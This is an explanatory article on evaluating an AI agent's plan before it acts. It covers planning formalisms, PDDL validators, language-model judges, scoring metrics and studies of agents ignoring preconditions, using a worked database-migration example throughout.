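# Evaluating an AI agent's plan before it acts

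## What is judged when a plan is judged

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read files, query a database, run commands or send messages. Many agents first write a plan that lists the intended steps, their order and the tools for each. Plan evaluation means judging that plan, ideally before the agent has carried out any of it. Rejecting a bad plan at that point wastes little work, whereas an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment may be unable to undo it.

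Much of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook definition of a planning problem, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, … that leads from s₀ to a goal state, where sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ). Agents working in a company rarely have access to T. Nobody has listed everything a shell command can do to the company's servers, so whoever judges the plan usually works from partial knowledge.

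### From goal to plan to action

Suppose a company gives an agent this job: move 40,000 customer records to a new database tonight. Downtime may last at most 10 minutes, the data may sit only on servers in the EU, and the move must cost less than $200. The application that uses the records needs a live table (the database structure that holds them) at all times. The agent writes:

1. Export the records from the old database.
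2. Clean the addresses with a US-hosted service.
3. Delete the old table.
4. Import the records into the new database (about 25 minutes).
5. Switch the application over to the new database.

Those five lines come from decomposition, the division of a goal into subtasks with dependencies between them. Cao and colleagues separate high-level planning, which breaks a task into subtasks, from low-level planning, which breaks each subtask into actions the agent can take. "Export the records" is a subtask that requires a login, a query, a file and a place to put the file, none of which appear in the list. An evaluator who reads only the five lines is judging only the high-level plan.

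The harness sits between the plan and the world. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it as the software around the model: the control loop, tools, memory and error-recovery logic. A common design is the ReAct loop, in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. The record of those actions and results is called the trajectory.

Agents differ in how much they plan before acting. In open-loop planning, the model fixes the whole sequence of actions from the initial state alone, while in closed-loop planning it chooses each action based on every state so far. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, argue that the right choice depends on how predictable the environment is, because a complete plan is useful only if the environment still matches it when the later steps are carried out. They acknowledge that this claim still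 lacks a clean test. They also report an experiment that gives some evidence against replanning by default. On well-defined data tasks, a complete plan revised on demand was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used a half to a third of the tokens.

This timing matters because a verdict applies to only one version of a plan. If the agent rewrites its plan after exporting the records, the approval of the old version does not cover the new one. Search is a harder case. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a search mode in which the agent drafts several candidate plans and executes all of them before a judge picks the most promising trajectory. That is fine in a simulated household, but it would not protect live customer records, because the agent would already have acted on them by the time the judge chose.

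### The forms a plan takes

Plans are usually written as numbered lists, though plain language allows other forms. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) compared numbered lists with checklists of requirements, pseudocode and narratives. One model wrote the plan and the same model or another carried it out, on 158 web tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. No form was consistently best. Narrative plans tended to suit GPT-4.1 mini as the executor, while checklists tended to suit Qwen2.5-VL. These models are small or ageing, and the differences were often only one or two tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the agent solved eight tasks (5.1%) at least once from a list and seven (4.4%) from a checklist. Still, the results are a reason to judge a plan in the form the executor will receive rather than in a tidied-up paraphrase.

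More structured forms give an evaluator more to check. HuggingGPT, covered in the multi-agent survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), turns a request into a graph of dependent tasks and sends each task to a specialist model. As such a graph, the database plan would have an edge from the export to the address cleaning, because the cleaning needs the exported file. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a plan in ordinary language and a tool chain, where every entry gives a tool, its arguments and a reason for the call. *Soteria* (2026) goes further and makes the agent write its plan in a small programming language. Typed variables carry data from one stage to the next, and guards (true-or-false conditions on the data collected so far) determine whether the next transition may happen.

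Cao and colleagues point out that translating a loose request into formal symbols often takes expert work, and that even a minor modelling error can make the whole attempt fail.

Some agents never list their steps, and their intentions are scattered through the free reasoning text the model produces while thinking, which the evaluator may not be able to see in full. This text can mix intentions with guesses, abandoned ideas and remarks about the last error, so someone has to extract a plan from it before the plan can be graded. The stated reasoning also may not fully reflect what determined the model's behaviour, which is known as the problem of faithfulness.

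Some agents write no plan, but they do not act at random. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed the plan from a coding agent's instructions and found that the agent fell back on workflows from its training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. Without a stated plan, meaning one the agent writes where an evaluator can read it, the evaluator has to infer the plan from the agent's actions.

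### Four questions about one plan

Judging a plan involves at least four questions: whether the plan can run, whether it would reach the goal, whether it respects the constraints, and whether the agent will follow it.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), citing Howey and colleagues (2004), sets out the textbook test for whether a plan can run. A plan is executable if the preconditions of every action hold in the state that the earlier actions have produced. An import, for instance, needs a file to import and a database that will accept it. A plan is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state. Executability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient, since a plan that exported the 40,000 records and stopped there would run without error but not reach the goal.

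*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) applies the same double test with VAL, a program that checks each step of a plan against a formal model of what actions require and change. For plans that pass, it also measures waste as an optimality gap. If the best possible plan takes 10 steps and the model's plan takes 12, the gap is (12 − 10)/10, or 0.2.

Constraints, the conditions a plan must satisfy besides reaching the goal, need a question of their own because of what validity leaves out. Validity depends on the final state, and the conditions on the database move concern the way there. Once the application is running on the new database, the records look the same whether the outage lasted four minutes or four hours, whichever servers they passed through and whatever the bill. (A formal model can fold such conditions into the goal, say by adding a running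 count of minutes offline to the state. Somebody has to think of it first.)

Sun and colleagues' results support the split. Their main measure, plan correctness, is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a plan is logically sound and executable and fully meets the objectives. This measure is useful for ranking models but gives little help in repairing a plan, so they also record types of error, including constraint violations. When GPT-5 wrote complete plans, 16.4% of them violated a constraint, while only 0.3% were based on a misreading of the goal.

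Whether the agent will follow the plan depends on the agent as much as on the plan. Liu and colleagues observe that in ordinary practice a plan is only advisory. The model chooses each step from its current context, and the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate. Plan adherence is how closely the agent's actions match the stated plan. Oota and colleagues measure the order of the steps separately, which distinguishes an agent that did all five steps of the database move in order from one that did them all but wrongly left cleaning the addresses until last.

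Before an agent acts, an evaluator can only predict whether it will follow its plan, unless the harness enforces the plan. Oota and colleagues built one harness that does this and another that only puts the plan in the prompt as a suggestion. In the enforcing harness, a router sends each task to an executor made for the declared type of plan, so the plan's structure controls what happens next.

High adherence does not show that a plan is good. As Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, an agent can stick strictly to a plan that does not solve the user's request. Plan quality, by contrast, is how good a plan is for its goal, given the information available when the agent wrote it. It depends on whether the plan can run, reach the goal and respect the constraints, and on how well the agent foresaw failure modes, the specific ways in which a step or the whole plan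 can go wrong. Luck does not affect plan quality, so a sound plan is still sound if it fails because a data centre loses power.

### Diagnosis and permission

People ask these questions about a plan for two purposes. The first is diagnosis, which means explaining failures and comparing models. Jia and colleagues designed their framework for this, so that developers can tell a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out. Sun and colleagues use scores the same way. They treat a low plan score as a sign of missing constraints or ill-chosen tools, and a high plan score on a failed task as a sign of a problem in execution. A wrong verdict in diagnosis mostly just wastes some of a developer's time.

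The other purpose of judging a plan is to decide whether it may run. *Soteria* gives the example of a plan to cancel a reservation under a rule that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The plan breaks the rule, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tools, and the planner has to repair it.

In coding tools, a person often decides whether a plan goes ahead. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, that blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Google's Gemini CLI has a similar read-only mode, in which the agent can also ask the user about the goal before it proposes a strategy. The announcement, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026), gives researching a database migration as a sample request.

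Many systems that approve or block an agent's actions never evaluate a plan. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a guardrail model that receives the original instruction, the current state of the interface and one proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The same guardrail is used offline, where its labels are test answers, and online, where it can block an action and send back feedback so that the agent proposes another.

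Approving actions one at a time is not the same as approving a plan. Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. All twelve models they tested produced correct next steps more often than correct complete plans, and a systematic gap remained when they compared the two on the same 300 underlying samples. This suggests that a series of sensible next steps can fail to make a sensible plan, although the study tested writing plans, and judging them may be different.

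### Model judges, and how to score them

When there is no formal model of the actions, the evaluator is often a model judge, a language model that grades a plan or trajectory against a rubric. Jia and colleagues give each judge one quality to grade, such as plan quality or plan adherence. The judge's prompt contains a fixed definition of that quality, a description of the agent and one or two human-labelled examples. The judge returns a score from 0 to 3 with its reasons.

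Precision and recall describe a judge's mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 plans have a serious fault, and a judge flags 32 plans, 16 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (16 of 32, or 50%), and recall is the share of faulty plans that the judge catches (16 of 20, or 80%). This judge misses four faulty plans and holds up 16 good ones. Recall usually matters more before an irreversible step, but a judge that flags every plan has perfect recall without separating good plans from bad. Both figures depend on knowing which plans are faulty. Jia and colleagues found that their judges sometimes flagged real errors missing from the human annotations, which counted as false alarms.

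Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. If two raters each pass 90% of plans at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for this. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means about as much agreement as chance would produce. Raters who agreed on 91% of those plans would have a kappa of (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5.

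Liu and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.99 when two people and an automatic script sorted 320 agent actions into phases such as editing code or running new tests. That sorting is fairly mechanical, and raters have far more room to disagree about whether a plan is good. Jia and colleagues also used alpha on a single judge, by running it several times on the same trajectory and treating each run as a separate rater. This measures consistency, so a judge that overlooked the same kind of fault on every run could still score close to 1.

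## Checking each step against a model of the actions

A plan validator needs a model of each action's preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take the action, and its effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. In Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, the arm can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing lies on top of it and the arm is empty. Afterwards the arm is holding the block, so the arm is no longer empty and the block is no longer on the table.

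Researchers usually write these rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL specification has two files (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). The domain file defines the types of objects, the possible facts about them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, for example a truck in Paris whose package has to reach London. One domain file works for any number of tasks, so after modeling its tools once, a company would have to update the model only when the tools change.

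In the simplest kind of PDDL, a state is just the set of facts that are true. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The agent can take a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Validating a plan is then a short routine:

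1. Start with the initial state.
2. Take the next step of the plan. If any of its preconditions is missing from the current state, reject the plan. Otherwise apply the step's effects to get the new state.
3. Repeat until no steps are left.
4. Accept the plan if the goal holds in the final state, and reject it otherwise.

Checking a plan means following one sequence of actions to its end, while finding a plan can mean searching through an enormous number of possible sequences. VAL, the usual validator for PDDL, reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions, so the agent has something specific to repair. Some validators first check that every line is a well-formed action, including the one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), which gives no partial credit and fails the whole plan if a single line is malformed.

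### The database plan under two models

Before a validator can check the plan to move 40,000 customer records, somebody has to write down the actions. A small model could look like this:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export records | Old table exists | Export file exists | |
| Clean addresses | Export file exists | File is clean | |
| Delete old table | Old table exists; new database holds a verified copy | | Old table exists |
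| Import records | File is clean | New database holds the records | |
| Verify copy | Old table exists; new database holds the records | New database holds a verified copy | |
| Switch application | New database holds the records | Application uses the new database | Application uses the old table |

At the start the old table exists and the application uses it. The goal is that the application uses the new database.

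Step 1 of the agent's plan exports the old table. The table exists, so the validator adds the export file to the state. Step 2 needs that file and cleans it. Step 3 deletes the old table, but deletion requires a verified copy in the new database. The state contains no such copy, because the import comes only in step 4 and no step verifies it. The validator therefore rejects the plan at step 3 and reports the missing copy. To repair the plan, the agent can import the records, verify the copy and switch the application over before it deletes the table.

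Suppose whoever wrote the model forgot about the copy, so that deleting a table requires only that the table exists. Step 3 then passes. Step 4 needs only the clean file, step 5 needs only the records in the new database, and at the end the application uses the new database. The validator accepts the same five lines it rejected before, although they are no safer. During the 25 minutes of the import, the application has no table, and the only full copy of the records may be a file that nobody has checked.

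The validator made no mistake in either run. A validator is sound if it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the model, so its guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Even the stricter model omits the fact that the application needs a table at all times, so the validator would accept a plan that verifies the copy, deletes the old table and only then switches the application over. Models can also be too strict. With this one, the validator would reject a plan that relied on a good backup stored somewhere other than the new database.

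### Models of real tools

*Soteria* gives every tool a contract of this kind. The contract for a payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and specify that the tool returns a confirmation number. Because the plans branch on results that the agent does not have yet, the verifier carries forward a formula that covers every state the plan could be in at that point, and checks that the formula guarantees the preconditions of the next call. It also looks for places where the plan could get stuck because none of the conditions for continuing holds. The fault in the cancellation example is that the plan tests the 24-hour limit but never checks whether the passenger has already flown, which another rule requires it to check.

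A language model drafts the contracts from the tool definitions and the company's policy documents. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and adding what is missing. If a tool later returns a result that its contract ruled out, the system stops execution, because the plan's approval relied on a false description of the tool.

On 207 tasks with four language models, no run under *Soteria* broke a specification. This is nearly guaranteed by the design, because a monitor blocks any call that would break one. The agents also completed more tasks than they did with the best alternative method, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and the benchmark. This second result is more informative because it shows that checking the plan did not make the agents safe simply by stopping them from acting.

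The verifier in *Prefix Executability* (2026) needs less modelling, because much of its checking requires only the list of tools and the plan itself. It rejects a plan if a step names a tool that does not exist, leaves out a required argument, or uses a value that neither the user nor an earlier step has supplied. It also rejects steps that lack a declared prerequisite or conflict with the state left by earlier steps, such as an update to an object that does not exist. In the database plan, it would catch an import placed before the export. It would catch the early deletion only if somebody had declared the verified copy as a prerequisite for deletion.

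All of these checks treat an action's effects as predictable, but a real import may fail one time in fifty. For systems with random behaviour, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points to probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. This method also requires someone to supply the failure rate.

### Language models as validators

Asking a language model whether a plan follows rules written in plain English avoids the work of writing a formal model, but early results were discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. In a separate call, GPT-4 judged each plan and sent back feedback, until it accepted a plan or 15 rounds had passed. According to VAL, 45 of the final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had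 accepted 38 of those.

That rate of 84% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would accept a fresh invalid plan. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so the count included invalid plans that it missed but left out those that it caught and sent back for rewriting. The comparison between whole systems does not have this problem. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems in one attempt, 55 with itself as the critic and 88 with VAL instead.

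Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, got almost the same Blocksworld results from GPT-4 (40%, 55% and 87%). They also tested how well it judged a fixed set of 500 plans, which included correct plans, plans with an impossible step, plans that stopped short of the goal, random plans and plans written by GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 64 of the 345 invalid plans (about 19%), according to the paper's main table, although the breakdown by type of plan adds up to only 49 (14%). It did worse on its own plans, accepting 17 of the 45 invalid ones.

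GPT-4 was much worse at explaining what was wrong with a plan than at judging whether the plan was valid. It flagged 70 of the 100 plans that the researchers had built with an impossible step, but correctly explained the error in only 8 of them. An agent that used such feedback to repair its plan would usually fix the wrong thing. Stechly and colleagues also tried giving no feedback. They asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times until VAL accepted an answer, which solved 72% of the problems. Much of VAL's benefit seems to have come from its reliable yes or no, though its feedback helped too.

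Both studies tested a model from 2023, so their results may not apply to current models. Somewhat newer models, from October 2024, did much better with a better prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). The prompt tells the model to check each action as the validator does, by looking up its preconditions, checking whether they hold, applying the action and writing out the resulting state. With this kind of self-critique and a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With VAL as the critic, it reached 91.5%.

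The routine seems to account for most of the gain. On a harder set with up to seven blocks, self-critique with the full instructions and no worked examples raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy was just 57.5% without the domain rules and the instruction to verify each action, with instructions only to reason through the plan. The critic's most common error was still accepting invalid plans.

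The best result for a language model as a validator comes from Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. They gave plans from PlanBench, a benchmark of classical planning problems, to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked whether each plan was valid. GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to low, was right 99.59% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time. GPT-4o's errors were mostly rejections of valid plans, the opposite of GPT-4's in 2023. It rejected about a third of the valid plans, while only 3% of the plans it accepted were invalid.

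So the old conclusion that language models cannot check plans no longer holds for small, fully specified problems. It is less clear how far the new result extends. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, as Corrêa and colleagues point out. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives some reason for caution about longer plans. In its experiments, transformers, the type of network behind language models, were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy held up in some domains but fell in one version of another domain. This is some evidence about the architecture, but a model trained only for this task differs greatly from GPT-5.

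Planning results also give indirect evidence that language models can track preconditions. On 360 new tasks from eight standard domains, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best specialised planning program. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Some of the models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and a model that can write such a plan must be tracking preconditions somehow. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and the researchers used VAL to tell its valid plans from the others. VAL also takes far less compute to run than a large language model, so there is little reason to replace it with a model judge where a formal model of the actions exists.

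### How often agents ignore preconditions

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) shows what can go wrong when no validator checks an agent's actions before it takes them. The researchers wrote 50 tasks in PDDL but gave the language models only an ordinary-language description of each, including all the rules. They then used VAL to check every plan and action against the hidden PDDL. The five domains were Blocksworld, a robot with two grippers, parcel logistics, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. Ten of the tasks were impossible. The shortest solutions to the other 40 ranged from 2 to 63 actions, though only five needed more than 30.

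GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each attempted every task with six prompting strategies and three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 runs. The models wrote a complete plan under each prompting strategy but acted one step at a time in the agent designs, where a single action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

Between 46% and 64% of the complete plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, depending on the prompting strategy. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that could run but did not reach the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to think step by step before planning, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks.

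Every model did worse when acting one step at a time, and the best agent solved only 40% of the problems. This is odd, because the agents could have written a complete plan first and then carried it out. They could also inspect the current state at no risk, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

One of the agent designs had a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before it ran. The critic made almost no difference to safety, as unmet preconditions ended 66% of runs with it and 67% of runs without it. The share of runs that used up their budget rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected proposal counted as a call. The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state, so it was unlikely to notice when the agent had lost track of it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest replacing the critic with a sound validator, which would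 return an error message instead of running a fatal action. They did not test whether the agents would then recover.

The models also rarely identified impossible tasks. They did so in 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those were on a single task in which the robot had no usable gripper. They wrongly labeled a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts. A validator alone cannot establish that a task is impossible, because rejecting ten plans does not prove that an eleventh would fail. That requires a proof or an exhaustive search, and when a task is described in ordinary language, it may not even be clear what counts as impossible.

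Elaborate prompting used many more tokens than a direct request and brought no clear gain. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its draft, used about five times as many and never improved success by more than five points. Its critique step could report only mechanical errors such as wrong names, so the result does not show whether self-critique can catch an unmet precondition. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model extends and scores several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and did worse for three of the four models. Thinking step by step used about three times as many and raised success by 15 to 20 points for three models. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 40 tasks a gain had to reach 25 points to be significant, so some of the smaller gains may be real.

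The researchers chose models without long built-in reasoning because the prompting strategies date from the era of such models. All four were well behind the frontier by October 2026. The 46% to 64% range is therefore a poor guide to how often the strongest current agents ignore preconditions, and Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that those agents do so much less. The method of checking each step still applies to them. In this study, it showed that most failures came from impossible steps rather than from plans that ran but missed the goal, which a success rate alone would have hidden.

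### Translating ordinary language into a formal plan

VAL cannot read a numbered list in English, so a plan in that form must first be translated. Ramani and colleagues had the language model do this in four steps. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable. The starting situation sets the initial values. Each action becomes a rule that changes some variables if its preconditions hold, and a counter keeps the actions in the plan's order. The goal becomes a formula saying that certain variables are eventually true. A model checker then evaluates the plan by searching the resulting formal model for violations of the formula.

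Translating plans into formal models and checking those was less accurate than asking the model directly. GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict 95.89% of the time, compared with 99.59% for its direct answers. The first figure excludes the 6.87% of plans whose translations the checker could not use, and counting those as failures lowers it to about 89%. With GPT-4o, about 35% of the translations were unusable, and the rest gave the right verdict only 52% of the time. The checker worked correctly, but the translations misstated the problem. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan meant.

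Translating into a formal model can still be worthwhile because a person can read the model, find an incorrect line and fix it, and the next check will use the correction. A direct verdict from GPT-5 is more likely to be right, but there is no guarantee that GPT-5 will apply a correction the next time.

An evaluator who can dictate the plan's format can make its steps easier to parse. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues required one action per line, with the exact names of actions and objects, and only 1.3% of the outputs were malformed, even from weak models. The starting situation and the goal are harder to get in a fixed format because they come from the user's request.

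Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, studied this part alone. They gave a language model the finished domain file and a description of a task, and asked for the task file. The system accepted the result only if it parsed, used the domain's vocabulary correctly, had a solution that passed VAL and satisfied a second language model that compared it with the description. The model had up to three attempts. An accepted file could still differ from the reference file in its initial state or goal. Files from newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also often passed the checks but matched the references less consistently. The gap was largest for problems that involve durations and quantities, as a database move with a 10-minute limit and a $200 budget does.

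Not every mismatch is an error. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that one description can have several valid encodings, so it tests only whether the resulting plans can run. That avoids penalising a correct but unusual translation, but it can let through a translation of the wrong task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested the translation of goals for video games and found that language models were often correct but made subtle errors. It traced some failures to ambiguity in the original wording.

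In the database example, suppose the validator uses the strict model of the actions, which includes the precondition on deletion. The user mentions that "we have a copy from last week", and the translator wrongly records this in the initial state as a verified copy in the new database. That one wrong fact is enough for step 3 to pass and the validator to accept the plan.

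## Judging how the goal is divided into steps

A plan can pass a validator and still divide the work badly. For example, a plan to export the customer records three times before importing them would be valid, because the extra exports don't violate any precondition. Judging how a plan divides the work requires looking at which steps the agent chose and how it arranged them.

The steps should cover the whole goal. The agent's plan for the database move doesn't, because no step checks that the copy is complete. Steps should also be a sensible size. A single step called "move the data" would hide the export, the import and everything that can go wrong between them, while a list of every keystroke would be useless as soon as a menu changed. Each step should come after the steps whose results it needs and use a tool that can do the job. The plan should contain no needless steps. The user never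 asked for clean addresses, so cleaning them makes sense only if the new database rejects uncleaned ones, which was an assumption in the formal model of the import.

### Matching steps against a reference plan

One way to put a number on these qualities is to compare the plan with a reference plan by someone who knows the job. Suppose the reference for the database move is export, clean, import, verify, switch, delete. Precision is then the share of the agent's steps that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's steps that appear in the agent's plan. F1 combines the two:

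F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals twice the number of shared steps divided by the total number of steps in both plans. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent cannot score well by listing forty steps in the hope of matching all six in the reference plan.

Suppose the scorer matches steps by type of action. All five of the agent's steps then appear in the reference, so precision is 5/5. The agent left out the verification, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. F1 is 2 × 5 / (5 + 6), or 0.91. The plan gets this high score even though it deletes the old table before the new database has any records. The score also doesn't reflect that the agent cleans the addresses on a US server, which the user's conditions rule out.

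To take account of order, the scorer can compare the links between steps as well. A numbered list does not declare its dependencies, so the simplest choice is to count each pair of neighbouring steps as a direct link. The agent's plan has four:

- export → clean
- clean → delete
- delete → import
- import → switch

The reference has five:

- export → clean
- clean → import
- import → verify
- verify → switch
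- switch → delete

Only export → clean is in both. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 5), or 0.22.

That figure probably exaggerates how badly the agent ordered its steps. The plan omits one step from the reference and misplaces another, and together these two errors break almost every link. A more lenient method compares the order of every pair of steps, whether or not they are neighbours. The agent's plan has 10 such pairs and the reference has 15. They share 8, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Because the result depends on the method, a score for order means little without its definition.

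A bigger problem is that the reference is only one of several good plans. The agent could follow the reference but switch the application over before verifying the copy. The strict model of the actions allows this, since both steps need only the imported records, and the old table is still there if the check fails. Or, if the new database can pull the records straight from the old one, the agent could do that, then clean the addresses, verify the copy, switch the application and delete the old table.

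| Plan | Shared steps | Step F1 | Shared links | Link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan | 5 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Reference, but switch before verify | 6 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Direct copy, clean, verify, switch, delete | 4 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.44 |

The direct copy is a reasonable plan and one step shorter than the reference, but it gets a much lower step score than the plan that deletes the table too early. The link scores rank the three plans better than the step scores do, but a plan still loses more than half the marks for swapping two steps that do not depend on each other.

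Declared dependencies would solve the second problem. If the plan listed the earlier steps that each step needs, verify and switch would both depend on import, whichever came first, and swapping them would not lower the score. The direct copy would still lose marks because its first step is not in the reference.

### Plans for contact-centre queries

In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) require plans to specify which steps depend on which. The plans use three tools to answer business questions about customer calls: a database query tool, a transcript search tool, and a language model that combines or reformats results. One question is how two quality scores compare on unresolved calls in which the sentiment went from negative to positive. The reference plan finds the unresolved calls, searches their transcripts for the change in sentiment, extracts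 the call IDs, fetches each score and compares them. Both fetches depend on the list of IDs but not on each other, so they can run at the same time.

To make a reference plan, the researchers had GPT-4o criticise and revise a first draft step by step, for up to four passes, and then had human annotators check the result. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. In one of two evaluations, it compared each new plan with the reference, calculated the step F1 and converted it to a seven-point rating. "Extremely Good" requires an F1 above 95%, "Very Good" above 85% and "Acceptable" above 60%. If steps are matched by type of action, the dangerous database plan would be rated "Very Good" and the direct copy only "Acceptable".

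The best of 14 models, o3-mini, got one of the top two ratings for 49.75% of its plans. (The paper gives 500 test queries, but 49.75% of 500 is not a whole number of plans. The published percentages fit 197 queries.)

The other evaluation scores seven qualities separately, for a total of 100 points. Choosing a suitable tool for each instruction and using the correct format are worth 20 points each. Having only one operation in each step and having a plan that would answer the whole query are worth 15 each. The last three qualities are worth 10 each: correct and minimal dependencies, no repeated work, and use of both the database and the transcripts when a question needs both. A plan could therefore get every dependency wrong and lose only 10 points directly.

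The two evaluations differ sharply on which models plan well. The following figures come from the runs whose prompts contained no examples of plan revisions.

| Model | Plans with a top-two rating | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 49.75% | 74.06 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.80% | 83.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.58% | 75.84 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score out of 100, and o3-mini had the second lowest, above only a tiny model whose plans almost never resembled the reference. Format accounts for about five of the nine points between the two. Since the same judge produced both sets of results, the disagreement comes mostly from what each evaluation counts. The choice of planner could easily depend on which evaluation is used.

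Dependencies were the easiest of the seven qualities. On average, the models earned 93% of the points for them, compared with 69% for matching tools to instructions and 71% for using both sources where needed. The high score on dependencies may reflect the domain, where most plans follow a similar pattern of filtering, fetching and combining. Plans of up to four steps did better than longer ones.

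Nathan and colleagues checked the judge by having people rank the three best versions of each plan. The judge agreed with the human rankings more than 90% of the time on dependencies, but only 79% of the time on whether each step was a single executable operation, the lowest agreement among the seven criteria. When GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge on a smaller set, the two judges' rankings of the 14 models had a correlation of 0.60, so the choice of judge could considerably affect the rankings.

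### How large a step should be

Two similar plans can look different if their steps differ in size. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Human experts had marked the intermediate states essential to each task. GPT-5 nano, a small model, turned these into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. GPT-5 nano also wrote its own plans, once in ordinary language and once in PDDL, and a language model matched their steps to those in the corrected plans.

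| | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps with a full match | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps with a partial match | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Average number of steps (human plans: 3.04) | 5.51 | 4.39 |

The model missed few of the human steps. Its plans differed mainly in dividing the work more finely, and whether that lowers its score depends on the scoring rule. For the plans in ordinary language, the share of the model's steps with a human counterpart (70.6%) can serve as precision. If a human step that the model split into several counts as covered, recall is 90.1% and F1 is about 0.79. If it does not, recall is 60.6% and F1 falls to about 0.65. When split steps count as covered, recall is nearly the same for PDDL (90.4%), so PDDL's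 advantage is mainly that it produces fewer extra steps.

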